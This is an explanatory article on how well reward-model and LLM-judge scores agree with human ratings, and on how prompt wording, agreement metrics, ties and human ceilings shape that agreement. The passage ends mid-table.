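# How agreement between reward-model scores and human judgements varies with prompt design

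## What is compared when a model's scores are checked against people's?

A single training run for a language model may need an enormous number of judgements about the quality of generated text. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers hand much of the scoring to two kinds of model. A reward model is a neural network, trained on human preferences, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) given written instructions to score, label or compare responses. Reward models mostly provide the training signal for chatbots in reinforcement learning from human feedback. LLM judges mostly grade finished systems, though developers also use them to produce preference data.

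The reason to trust either kind is that its scores match human judgement. For LLM judges, this claim goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons between chatbot answers in the paper's MT-Bench test, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Both figures exclude ties; with ties included, they were 66% and 63%.

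Few later studies check for themselves whether a model's scores match people's. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against people. Scores can also match in several different ways, and a change of prompt can improve one kind of match while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. A claim that a new prompt "raised agreement" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of agreement was measured.

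### How a reward model gets its numbers

Training starts from comparisons. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, and picks the better one. Nobody has to give a score. To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each response $a$ has a hidden quality $r(x,a)$, and the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ depends only on the difference between the two qualities, as *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sets out:

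$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training then adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become probable. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the quantity that training minimises (the loss) is

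$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons in the data. If the chosen response already leads by two points, the comparison adds only 0.13 to the loss. If it trails by two points, it adds 2.13, and the next training step pushes its score up relative to the other's. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

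The network is usually a language model with a small addition. In the most common design, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model processes the prompt and response together, and a linear layer turns its internal state at the last token (a word or part of one) into the score.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the level of a score is arbitrary. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so training doesn't guarantee that a 3 on one question means the same as a 3 on another. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"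 One model gave "LOVE" about 4.6 and "murderers" about −9.5. The order makes sense, but the numbers aren't on any scale that people have used.

The comparison also mostly ignores how strongly people preferred a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that when annotators give graded ratings, these are usually reduced to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta included the size of the preference in the loss for Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

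The standard test for reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of human comparisons held out from training in which the model scores the preferred response higher. The model scores each response separately, and the higher score counts as its choice. *JudgeBench* (2024) uses the same method to compare reward models with judges that see both responses at once. A reward model's scores can't be called "one point too generous" unless somebody has first mapped them onto a human scale.

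### The judge prompt

An LLM judge gets its standard from the judge prompt, the full text that tells it what to do. A short one might run like this:

> You will see a question and an answer to it. Rate how helpful the answer is. A helpful answer is correct and deals with everything the question asks. Use a whole number from 1 (no help at all) to 5 (nothing important missing). For example, an answer that names the right medicine but omits the dose scores 3. Reply with the number only.

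The first two sentences state the task and the third gives the criterion. A rubric is a longer set of written criteria that describes what each score or label requires. The scale follows the criterion, with words describing its two ends. After that there is an example, and then the answer format, which lets a program read the score.

Many prompts leave some of these out. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested judges using prompts with three levels of detail. Their shortest prompt for rating the sentiment of a sentence contains a task, a scale from 1 to 7 with three labelled points, and a format. The middle one has fuller instructions and three scored examples. The longest describes every point on the scale and gives scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure, and more examples.

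The prompt above is for pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one response at a time. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. A widely used pairwise prompt, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists six factors to weigh, from helpfulness to level of detail, and instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses.

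An ordinary reward model takes none of this as input. Its standard comes from the labels, which, as Christian and colleagues note, depend on how crowdworkers interpreted guidelines that developers wrote. To change the standard, a developer has to collect new labels or retrain. With an LLM judge, the developer can edit a paragraph of the prompt. This is convenient, but it also means that two teams can use the same model to measure "helpfulness" and be measuring different things.

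### Two places where wording enters

The wording of a prompt can vary in two places. The first is the question that the response answers. For example, the same paragraph about coffee and heart disease could be presented as the answer to "Is coffee bad for the heart?" or to "Is coffee safe for the heart?" The response is identical, but a reward model computes $r(x,a)$ from a different $x$, so the score may change. An LLM judge also reads the question, so its score may change too. The second place is the judge's instruction, which only LLM judges have.

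Changing the question and rewording the instruction need different experiments. A new question can change the right score, since a response may answer one question well and another badly, so a shift in the model's score is an error only if people's ratings don't shift with it. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should leave the score the same.

Human raters also work from instructions, which may differ from the judge's. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's survey, the human raters saw a verbal label for each of the seven points on the sentiment scale, while the shortest judge prompt labelled only three. Such a difference can cause some of the gap between a judge's scores and people's, however good the judge is.

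### Four responses and ten numbers

Suppose people rate four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model's scores have the same order and spacing as people's, but none of them match because each is one point higher.

Correlation captures the first fact. Pearson's $r$, with $h_i$ for the human score of response $i$, $m_i$ for the judge's, and bars for averages, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

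The formula subtracts each rater's average, which removes any constant offset, and the division removes any difference in spread. In the example both sets of deviations are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so $r$ is exactly 1. Spearman's rho is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on the order of the scores, not their spacing. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Rho and tau are both 1 in the example. When there are no ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a tau of 0.5.

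The second fact needs measures of agreement. Exact agreement, the share of items with identical scores, is 0. Cohen's kappa corrects this share for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. People give scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the judge gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. They would agree by chance on a 2, a 3 or a 4 with probability 1/16 each, so $p_e$ is 3/16, or about 0.19. Since $p_o$ is 0, kappa is (0 − 0.19)/(1 − 0.19), or about −0.23, which is worse than chance.

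Kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and can count small disagreements less than large ones. In the example, alpha is −0.12 if the five scores are treated as unrelated labels and 0.71 if they are treated as evenly spaced points on a scale, so a reported alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which setting was used.

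Two simpler measures describe the size of the gap between the judge's scores and the human's. Signed bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human's, which is +1 here. Mean absolute error is the average gap ignoring sign, which is also 1.

Suppose one edit to the judge prompt adds a warning that the top score is for flawless responses only, and every score drops by a point, to 1, 2, 3, 4. Another edit changes the scores unevenly, to 2, 1, 4, 3.

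| Measure | Before: 2, 3, 4, 5 | First edit: 1, 2, 3, 4 | Second edit: 2, 1, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Exact agreement | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (labels) | −0.12 | 1 | −0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ruler) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.65 |
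| Signed bias | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first edit raises kappa from below chance to perfect, but someone who looked only at correlation would report that the prompt made no difference. The second edit removes the bias entirely but makes the judge worse. An instruction can shift the judge's scores or change how it ranks the responses, and correlations reflect only the change in ranking.

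A change in the level of the scores doesn't matter for picking the best of ten drafts if their order stays the same, but it does matter for exam grades. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports correlations, mean absolute error, and a separate kappa for pass/fail decisions, because a judge that is uniformly too strict can correlate highly with the examiners and still fail candidates they would pass.

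### How far the measures part in practice

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on checking answers against reference answers, using 1,994 items that three people had also scored. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average. Of these, 27 also had kappas with individual raters within or above the human range, while the other nine passed on correlation but failed on agreement. The paper illustrates how this can happen with a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, and so has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

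A scorer can also have a small average bias but large errors, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. On the sentiment ratings of Vaugrante and Hagendorff, an older word-list program called TextBlob had an average signed bias of 0.02 points on the seven-point scale, smaller than the typical LLM judge's 0.07. But its mean absolute error was 1.46 points, against 0.37 for the judges.

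Pearson's r, kappa and alpha can show broadly similar patterns, as they did for a set of judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). This is expected when judges differ mainly in how well they order the responses and little in how harsh they are. But editing the scale or the strictness of an instruction can make the measures diverge, so this similarity does not show that they will agree across different prompts.

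Chance correction and ties cause most of the remaining confusion. If people accept 90% of responses and a judge accepts all of them, the two agree on 90% of responses, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a less extreme case in which one study had a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a much bigger gap between exact agreement and kappa when they ran 21 judges on the MT-Bench comparisons. Exact agreement was between 0.79 and 0.85, while kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first, second, tie) were equally common, $p_e$ would be 1/3, and an agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes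 from ties, because their exact-agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people had called a tie. Their advice to report kappa still holds.

Ties can also make a judge seem to disagree with people more than it does. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and two LLM judges compared research ideas in pairs. Human and judge gave the same verdict on about 64% of comparisons and picked opposite winners on at most 10%. In most of their disagreements, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Two people gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and picked opposite winners on 10%. A prompt that merely discourages the judge from declaring ties would change the rate of matching verdicts a lot but might barely change the rate of opposite winners.

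People often treat two other measures, repeat agreement and paraphrase agreement, as evidence of a judge's quality, although neither uses human ratings. Repeat agreement is how often a judge returns the same verdict when the identical prompt is run again. Paraphrase agreement is how often it does so when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. A judge can be very consistent and still be wrong; for example, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a repeat agreement of 0.992 in tests by Norman and colleagues, among the highest they recorded, but it favoured one position so strongly that responses there won about 69% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would have chosen each position 50% of the time.

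### Single items and whole systems

Judges can also be checked on how they rank whole systems, rather than on single responses or pairs. Many users want to know which of several chatbots is best, and they average hundreds of verdicts to find out. They would accept a judge that made mistakes on individual items as long as the final ranking was right. To check a judge at this level, researchers rank the systems once by human votes and once by the judge's verdicts, then compute tau or rho between the two rankings.

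A judge that often disagrees with people on individual comparisons can still identify the system they prefer when its verdicts are averaged. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 70% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with the human choice only 60% of the time, with errors that fall at random. Its win rate for X is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, so X still comes out ahead, given enough comparisons. But if the errors favour Y enough to put it ahead, perhaps because the judge over-rewards Y's formatting, more comparisons will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

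Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement on both individual contests and the ranking of systems, using the same data. Five judges re-judged 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The median kappa with the votes was 0.22. For the ranking of nine systems, tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67, below the researchers' preset threshold of 0.8. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that judge and voters order two pairs differently, and a tau of 0.17 means they order fifteen differently. The two judges at 0.89, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked the systems almost as the voters did, even though their kappas on individual contests were only 0.27 and 0.30.

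Those kappas probably understate the judges. Han and Kim kept only contests in which the user had picked a winner, but the judges could declare a tie and did so in 12% to 22% of cases, each of which counts as a disagreement. Each contest also has only one person's vote, and that person may have had unusual taste. But the lowest-scoring judge, GPT-6 Luna, failed on 16 of 23 system pairs to reliably identify which system people preferred at any sample size Han and Kim tried, up to 100 verdicts per pair. This fits a systematic bias better than random error.

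The judge that agrees best with people on individual items may not be the one that agrees best on how systems rank. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked candidate judges by both criteria and got substantially different orders, even when both used human judgements from the same dataset. System-level agreement also depends on which systems are compared. A high tau is easy to get when the systems range from terrible to excellent, but *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search engines, found that LLM judges had trouble ordering a group of strong systems that were close together.

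A prompt edit that reduces random errors will raise agreement on individual items but may not change a system ranking that was already correct. If the edit instead removes a bias towards one system's style, it can reorder the ranking while barely changing kappa.

### The human ceiling

No judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves, and noise in human ratings lowers even an ideal judge's correlation with them. This limit, called the human ceiling, varies widely with the task. In the study by Han and colleagues, three raters who checked answers against a reference had an average pairwise kappa of 0.80. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data, human alpha was 0.86 for the sentiment of sentences and 0.68 for their toxicity. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) calculate an alpha of 0.23 among nine computer science students who rated the readability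 of code. An LLM judge with an alpha of 0.25 against individual raters would fail on sentiment but do about as well as a student on readability.

A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, so the human–human figure can't simply be quoted as the ceiling. If 80% of people prefer answer A in a comparison, two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always picks A, the majority's choice, agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

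Pooling the human ratings further biases the comparison in the judge's favour. Most researchers treat the mean or median of several raters' scores as the truth. If three raters give 2, 3 and 4, the median is 3, and a judge that answers 3 matches it perfectly even though no two raters agree. He et al. object that the judge is compared with a smoothed target and each person with other noisy individuals, yet the two results are presented side by side as if they were comparable. They instead hold out each human rater in turn, compare that person with the median of the remaining raters, and use the result as the baseline for the judge. They applied this method to three software-engineering datasets, using the judge that each original study had reported as its best. All of these judges fell below the matched human baseline overall.

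Some model judges had seemed to outperform people on the most disputed items. Part of that apparent advantage comes from how the items were chosen, because selecting those on which these particular raters disagreed necessarily lowers the raters' agreement. When He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage in rating the summaries' content.

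The ceiling also varies within a dataset. Six people rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on a code change) described the change, and they were unanimous on only 8.5%. They also rated how well the messages explained the reason for the change. On each criterion, the most disputed group contained between 45% and 50% of the messages, with a human alpha of 0.24 to 0.40. If a prompt edit doesn't improve agreement on those messages, the edit may be poor, or there may be no shared human view for the model to match. Telling the two apart requires several ratings per item, kept separate. According to He and colleagues, the held-out comparison needs at least four raters, because with three, the median of the remaining two is hardly steadier than one person's score.

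## Does the wording of the question change how well a reward model matches people?

In many experiments, rewording a question changed the scores that reward models gave to the same responses. Few of these experiments show whether the scores then matched human judgements better or worse, because that requires human ratings for each wording, which researchers have seldom collected.

### "Greatest", "best" and "worst"

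Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also ran the experiment with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and each was built on a language model from one of two families, Meta's Llama 3, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or Google's Gemma 2, with about 256,000.

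The researchers compared the scores with two lists of words that human experts had coded for sentiment (emotional tone). One list labels words as positive or negative, and the other rates them from −5 to 5. When the question used "greatest", more positive words scored higher. "Best" gave nearly the same scores in every model. When the question used "worst", negative words scored higher than positive ones.

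The researchers also fitted separate lines to the positive and negative words. The line for positive words was steeper in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and in nine for "best", meaning that those models' scores separated pleasant words from wonderful ones more sharply than bad words from horrific ones. For "worst", the line for negative words was steeper on average, but it was steeper in only five of the ten models.

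Christian and colleagues compare this to a framing effect in people. People asked which of two holidays they prefer tend to pick the one with more good features, while people asked which to cancel tend to pick the one with more bad features, even when it is the same holiday. The parallel is loose because nobody asked people to rate the words as answers to the three questions, and a perfectly accurate scorer might produce the same slopes. For example, "litter" and "murder" are both wrong answers to "What is the greatest thing ever?", so there is little reason for their scores to differ much.

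Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few scored well on both, although each token's two scores would mirror each other if the questions were exact opposites. Those that scored well on both include "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). Those that scored badly on both include fragments of code, which answer neither question, but also insults and ordinary words for groups of people. In the smallest model, "Jews" and "Africans" had the lowest combined scores of all the tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share, below every meaningless fragment of code, though a low score for these words is right when the question asks for the worst thing ever. The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses of the training data, so the model learns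 to give them low scores whatever the question.

Common words scored higher than rare ones by a statistically significant margin in ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But common words also tend to be pleasant, and with sentiment held constant, the counts became two, five and eight. The evidence that frequency itself raises scores is therefore good only for the "worst" question, where the pleasantness of common words had obscured the effect.

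### The comparison with EloEverything

Christian and colleagues took their human judgements from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks "Which do you rank higher?" The site ranks the items from these votes using the Elo system, which rates chess players from their wins and losses. The data contain 1,805,124 comparisons by 12,515 users, covering about 7,500 items. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

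The mean Kendall's tau between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, with a range of 0.22 to 0.39 across the ten models. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.29 means that a model and the voters put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Pairs of models had a mean tau of 0.55, or about 78% of pairs in the same order, so the models have much in common that they don't share with the voters. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The voters ranked "Universe" first, while the models gave it a mean rank of 320. The gaps were widest for sexual content and for some groups of people. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th for the voters and 5,913th on average for the models, and "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the voters and 6,591st for the models.

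Agreement was higher among the 100 items that people ranked highest (tau 0.19) than among the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). The researchers see this as a weakness at the bottom of the scale, and note that most models placed "The Holocaust", which voters ranked last, substantially higher. The example is striking, but the two taus are weak evidence of a general problem. Both should be lower than the 0.29 for the full ranking, since items within a narrow slice of a ranking are harder to order. If a model ordered 100 items at random, its tau would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.11 could be chance. Averaging over ten models doesn't reduce this noise much, because they all score the same items and largely agree with one another.

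The figure of 0.29 is hard to interpret. The voters were whoever visited the site, not a representative sample. The average item appeared in 479 comparisons, but "Mac Miller" appeared in only six, so parts of the human ranking are very noisy. There are no data on individual users, so nobody can calculate how well one voter's ranking would match another's and use that as a ceiling for judging 0.29.

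The people and the models also answered different questions. People were asked "Which do you rank higher?", with no criterion given. "Gravity" came 7th and "Breathing" about 16th, which suggests that many voters were judging importance. A model that scores answers to "the greatest ever" could reasonably put hope or imagination above gravity, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in wording.

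Christian and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the phrasing by repeating the comparison with the original "in one word" question and with "What is the single thing, person, or concept that humans most prefer?" Colour-coded matrices compare each model with the voters under each wording and with itself across wordings, but the main text gives a tau only for "the greatest ever". Because all three wordings ask for something good, the check helps test whether the 0.29 result depends on one phrase, but it can't show what happens when the question asks for something bad.

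### When a change of sign is correct

In the paper, the reward-model scores agree weakly with people under a positive question and reverse under a negative one. This doesn't show that changing one word can turn agreement into disagreement, because the voters never answered the "worst" question.

Suppose people rank kindness above pizza and pizza above cancer. A faultless reward model ranks the three items in that order for "greatest" and in reverse for "worst". Its tau against the single human ranking is therefore 1 for "greatest" and −1 for "worst", even though both of its rankings are correct. A tau of 1 for both prompts would be worrying, because it would mean the model's ranking did not change with the question.

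Reversing the human ranking would only partly fix the comparison, because people's answers to "greatest" and "worst" are probably not mirror images either. A filing cabinet, for example, is a poor answer to both questions. A fair test would ask people both questions, with the same items and context that the models get, and compute a tau for each. Without such data, the experiment shows that reward models respond to the framing in the right direction, but not whether they match people better under one framing than the other.

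### Fifty-four wordings and two families of models

Three questions are also very few. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the same ten models with 54 wordings, 27 positive and 27 negative. This time the researchers looked at words that psychologists had sorted by value. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

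Under positive wordings, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed under negative wordings. The effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Communion words were still common at the top in both families. In the Gemma-based models, they filled an average of 5 of the top ten places, and agency words filled none. In the Llama-based models, communion words filled an average of 3.67 places and agency words 2.33.

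That reversal makes sense, since a model that rates freedom highly as the best thing should rate it low as the worst. But Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did under both positive and negative wordings, and Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher under both. These words seem to get a bonus whatever the question, similar to the one for common words, because a score that tracked how good or bad the thing is would rise under one wording and fall under the other.

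The agency and communion difference is present before any training on human preferences. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma language models assign to the words, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data. The study has no human ratings of the words as answers, so it doesn't show which family is closer to people. But the result means that two reward models trained on the same human choices can respond differently to the same change of wording.

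### How far the score depends on the question

Early reward models often failed to adjust their scores when a change of wording changed a question's meaning. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pairs of similar-looking questions that need different answers, such as one about the primary colours in additive colour models and one about those in subtractive models. Reward models with 7 billion parameters gave the right answer the higher score 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while people chose the right answer 83% of the time.

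Current models do better, but by less than their benchmark results might suggest. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) took 1,097 requests and had language models write four responses to each in clearly different styles, then four versions of the request, each suited to a different response. For instance, one version asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave its top score to the intended response 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the intended response isn't a human preference, because language models wrote and checked the material and people inspected a fifth of it.

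In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how well reward-model scores match human ratings when the model isn't given the question. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 378 questions that had four rated responses each. For each question, they averaged the reward model's four scores and the four human ratings. Across questions, the correlation between the two averages was 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the model. When they replaced every question with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and left the responses unchanged, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The models' average scores then barely distinguished questions with good answers from those with poor ones. Such pairings are rare in reward models' training data, so the unusual input may explain part of the fall.

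In mathematics, the question seems to matter much less. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that when reward models picked the best of several solutions, deleting the problem statement had only a minor effect, while attaching the wrong problem harmed their choices the most. These solutions all answer the same problem, and a worked solution usually repeats enough of the problem for its steps to be checked. The responses alone may not contain enough information to compare answers to different questions.

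Reward models' scores also vary more from question to question than human ratings do. In the original HelpSteer dataset, differences between questions account for 26% of the variation in human ratings, but for 45% to 65% of the variation in the scores of the six main models in the *Poolwise* study. In the later HelpSteer2 dataset, they account for practically none of the variation in human ratings, but for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores.

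A reward model's average score for a question carries some real information about response quality, mixed with shifts that people's ratings don't share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top-scoring 30% of HelpSteer responses, which had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average for that question, estimated from separately generated responses. The average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, even though the order of responses to each question stayed the same. A correlation computed over many questions reflects both the quality information and the unshared shifts, so it can change with the set of questions even if the model orders the responses to each one equally well.

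### The same question in other words

Paraphrasing is a stricter test, because the correct ranking should stay the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that uses pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. It alters these pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which response wins, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks, and comments added to computer code. The researchers tested ten leading models, and accuracy fell substantially across all types and sizes, in many cases to below chance. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

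Many of these alterations are much harsher than a paraphrase. Wu and colleagues separate the two for a reward model that they trained themselves by ordinary methods, and for a second one that they trained to resist rewording:

| RewardBench subset | Ordinary model: original accuracy | Drop after paraphrase | Drop after other changes | Resistant model: original accuracy | Drop after paraphrase | Drop after other changes |
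|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.9 | 90.5% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 6.6 | 17.1 | 66.4% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.1 | 78.9% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 | 21.9 | 84.9% | 5.5 | 16.6 |

For the ordinary model, the drop from paraphrasing was between 5 and 12 percentage points. Some of that drop may not be error, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some. The question's wording can't account for all of it either, because the paraphrases also reworded both responses.

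To train the resistant model, Wu and colleagues added a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of each response $y$ to the training data and minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big]$$

where $s$ is the rating in the data. The first term pulls the score towards that rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. The weight $\alpha$, which they set to 10, determines how much the second term counts. They also tried paraphrasing the questions, but this worked less well in early tests.

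The resistant model's accuracy dropped less, but it didn't always end up matching people better than the ordinary model. It started with lower accuracy on every subset. After the changes, it was 3 to 4 points ahead on three of them, but on Safety it finished at 73.1%, below the ordinary model's 75.3%.

*RMGAP* isolates the effect of wording better, because its responses stay fixed. Each version of a request has three wordings with the same meaning, so a model should put the four responses in exactly the same order under all three. Zhou and Li found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did so 58% of the time. The criterion is strict, since one swap between two nearly equal responses counts as a failure.

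This kind of paraphrase agreement was largely separate from accuracy. Two models that take their scores from a chatbot's word probabilities picked the intended response in only about 55% of pairs, close to chance, yet they kept their order 56% to 59% of the time. The large general model Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four responses at once, had almost the same pairwise accuracy as the Skywork model (both about 70%) but kept its order only 16% of the time.

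### Biases towards particular wording in the response

Reward models are also sensitive to the wording of the response, and there the direction of the error is often predictable. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of current rankings. In one experiment, they compared incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems with correct solutions that were either of ordinary length (averaging 171 words) or padded (averaging 477 words). An older model picked the correct solutions more often when they were padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the known preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one.

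Hedging also had a large effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one stated without doubt, even though honest doubt should make a wrong answer score higher.

Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases without retraining. They took the model's internal state (a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$) for hedged and for direct answers, and used the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction $\mathbf{p}$. Subtracting the part of each state that lies along this direction,

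$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p},$$

leaves the final scoring layer with much less information about hedging. The same method reduced the biases for length and for the position of an answer, with little loss of accuracy on a general test. It did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, or for a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. Those two seem to be entangled with features that the model also uses to judge quality.

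## What happens to agreement when a judge's instruction is reworded?

Developers who want the same thing judged rarely word the judge's instruction the same way. In experiments from 2026, rewordings meant to keep the meaning changed many individual verdicts but barely affected the judges' correlation with human ratings.

### Five wordings of one request

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took existing judge prompts for six kinds of task, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply is interesting or whether an answer is correct, and had the language model Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each. For example, one original asks "Is the response understandable?", and one of its rewordings asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models judged items from 12 datasets using all five wordings. Not every task suits every dataset,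 so there were 33 task-dataset combinations, or 825 conditions across all models and wordings. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, close to zero.

Several checks tested whether the wordings were equivalent. Human reviewers read the rewordings, and a program that compares the meaning of texts gave pairs of wordings an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, although they shared only 38% of their vocabulary. Three annotators also rated whether each pair of prompts asked for the same task, and their average rating was 76 out of 100. That is high, but some real differences may remain.

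There were two baselines. When each model judged 100 items five times with an unchanged prompt, Fleiss' kappa between the runs was 0.89. Ten freelance annotators also rated 650 items using the same set of wordings, with a kappa of 0.80. The human figure is less reliable than it looks, since Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was only 0.63. But it also includes disagreement between different people, which is absent when a single model is compared with itself.

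Across the five wordings, the models' average kappa was 0.40:

| What the judge rates | Answer format | Mean kappa across wordings | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
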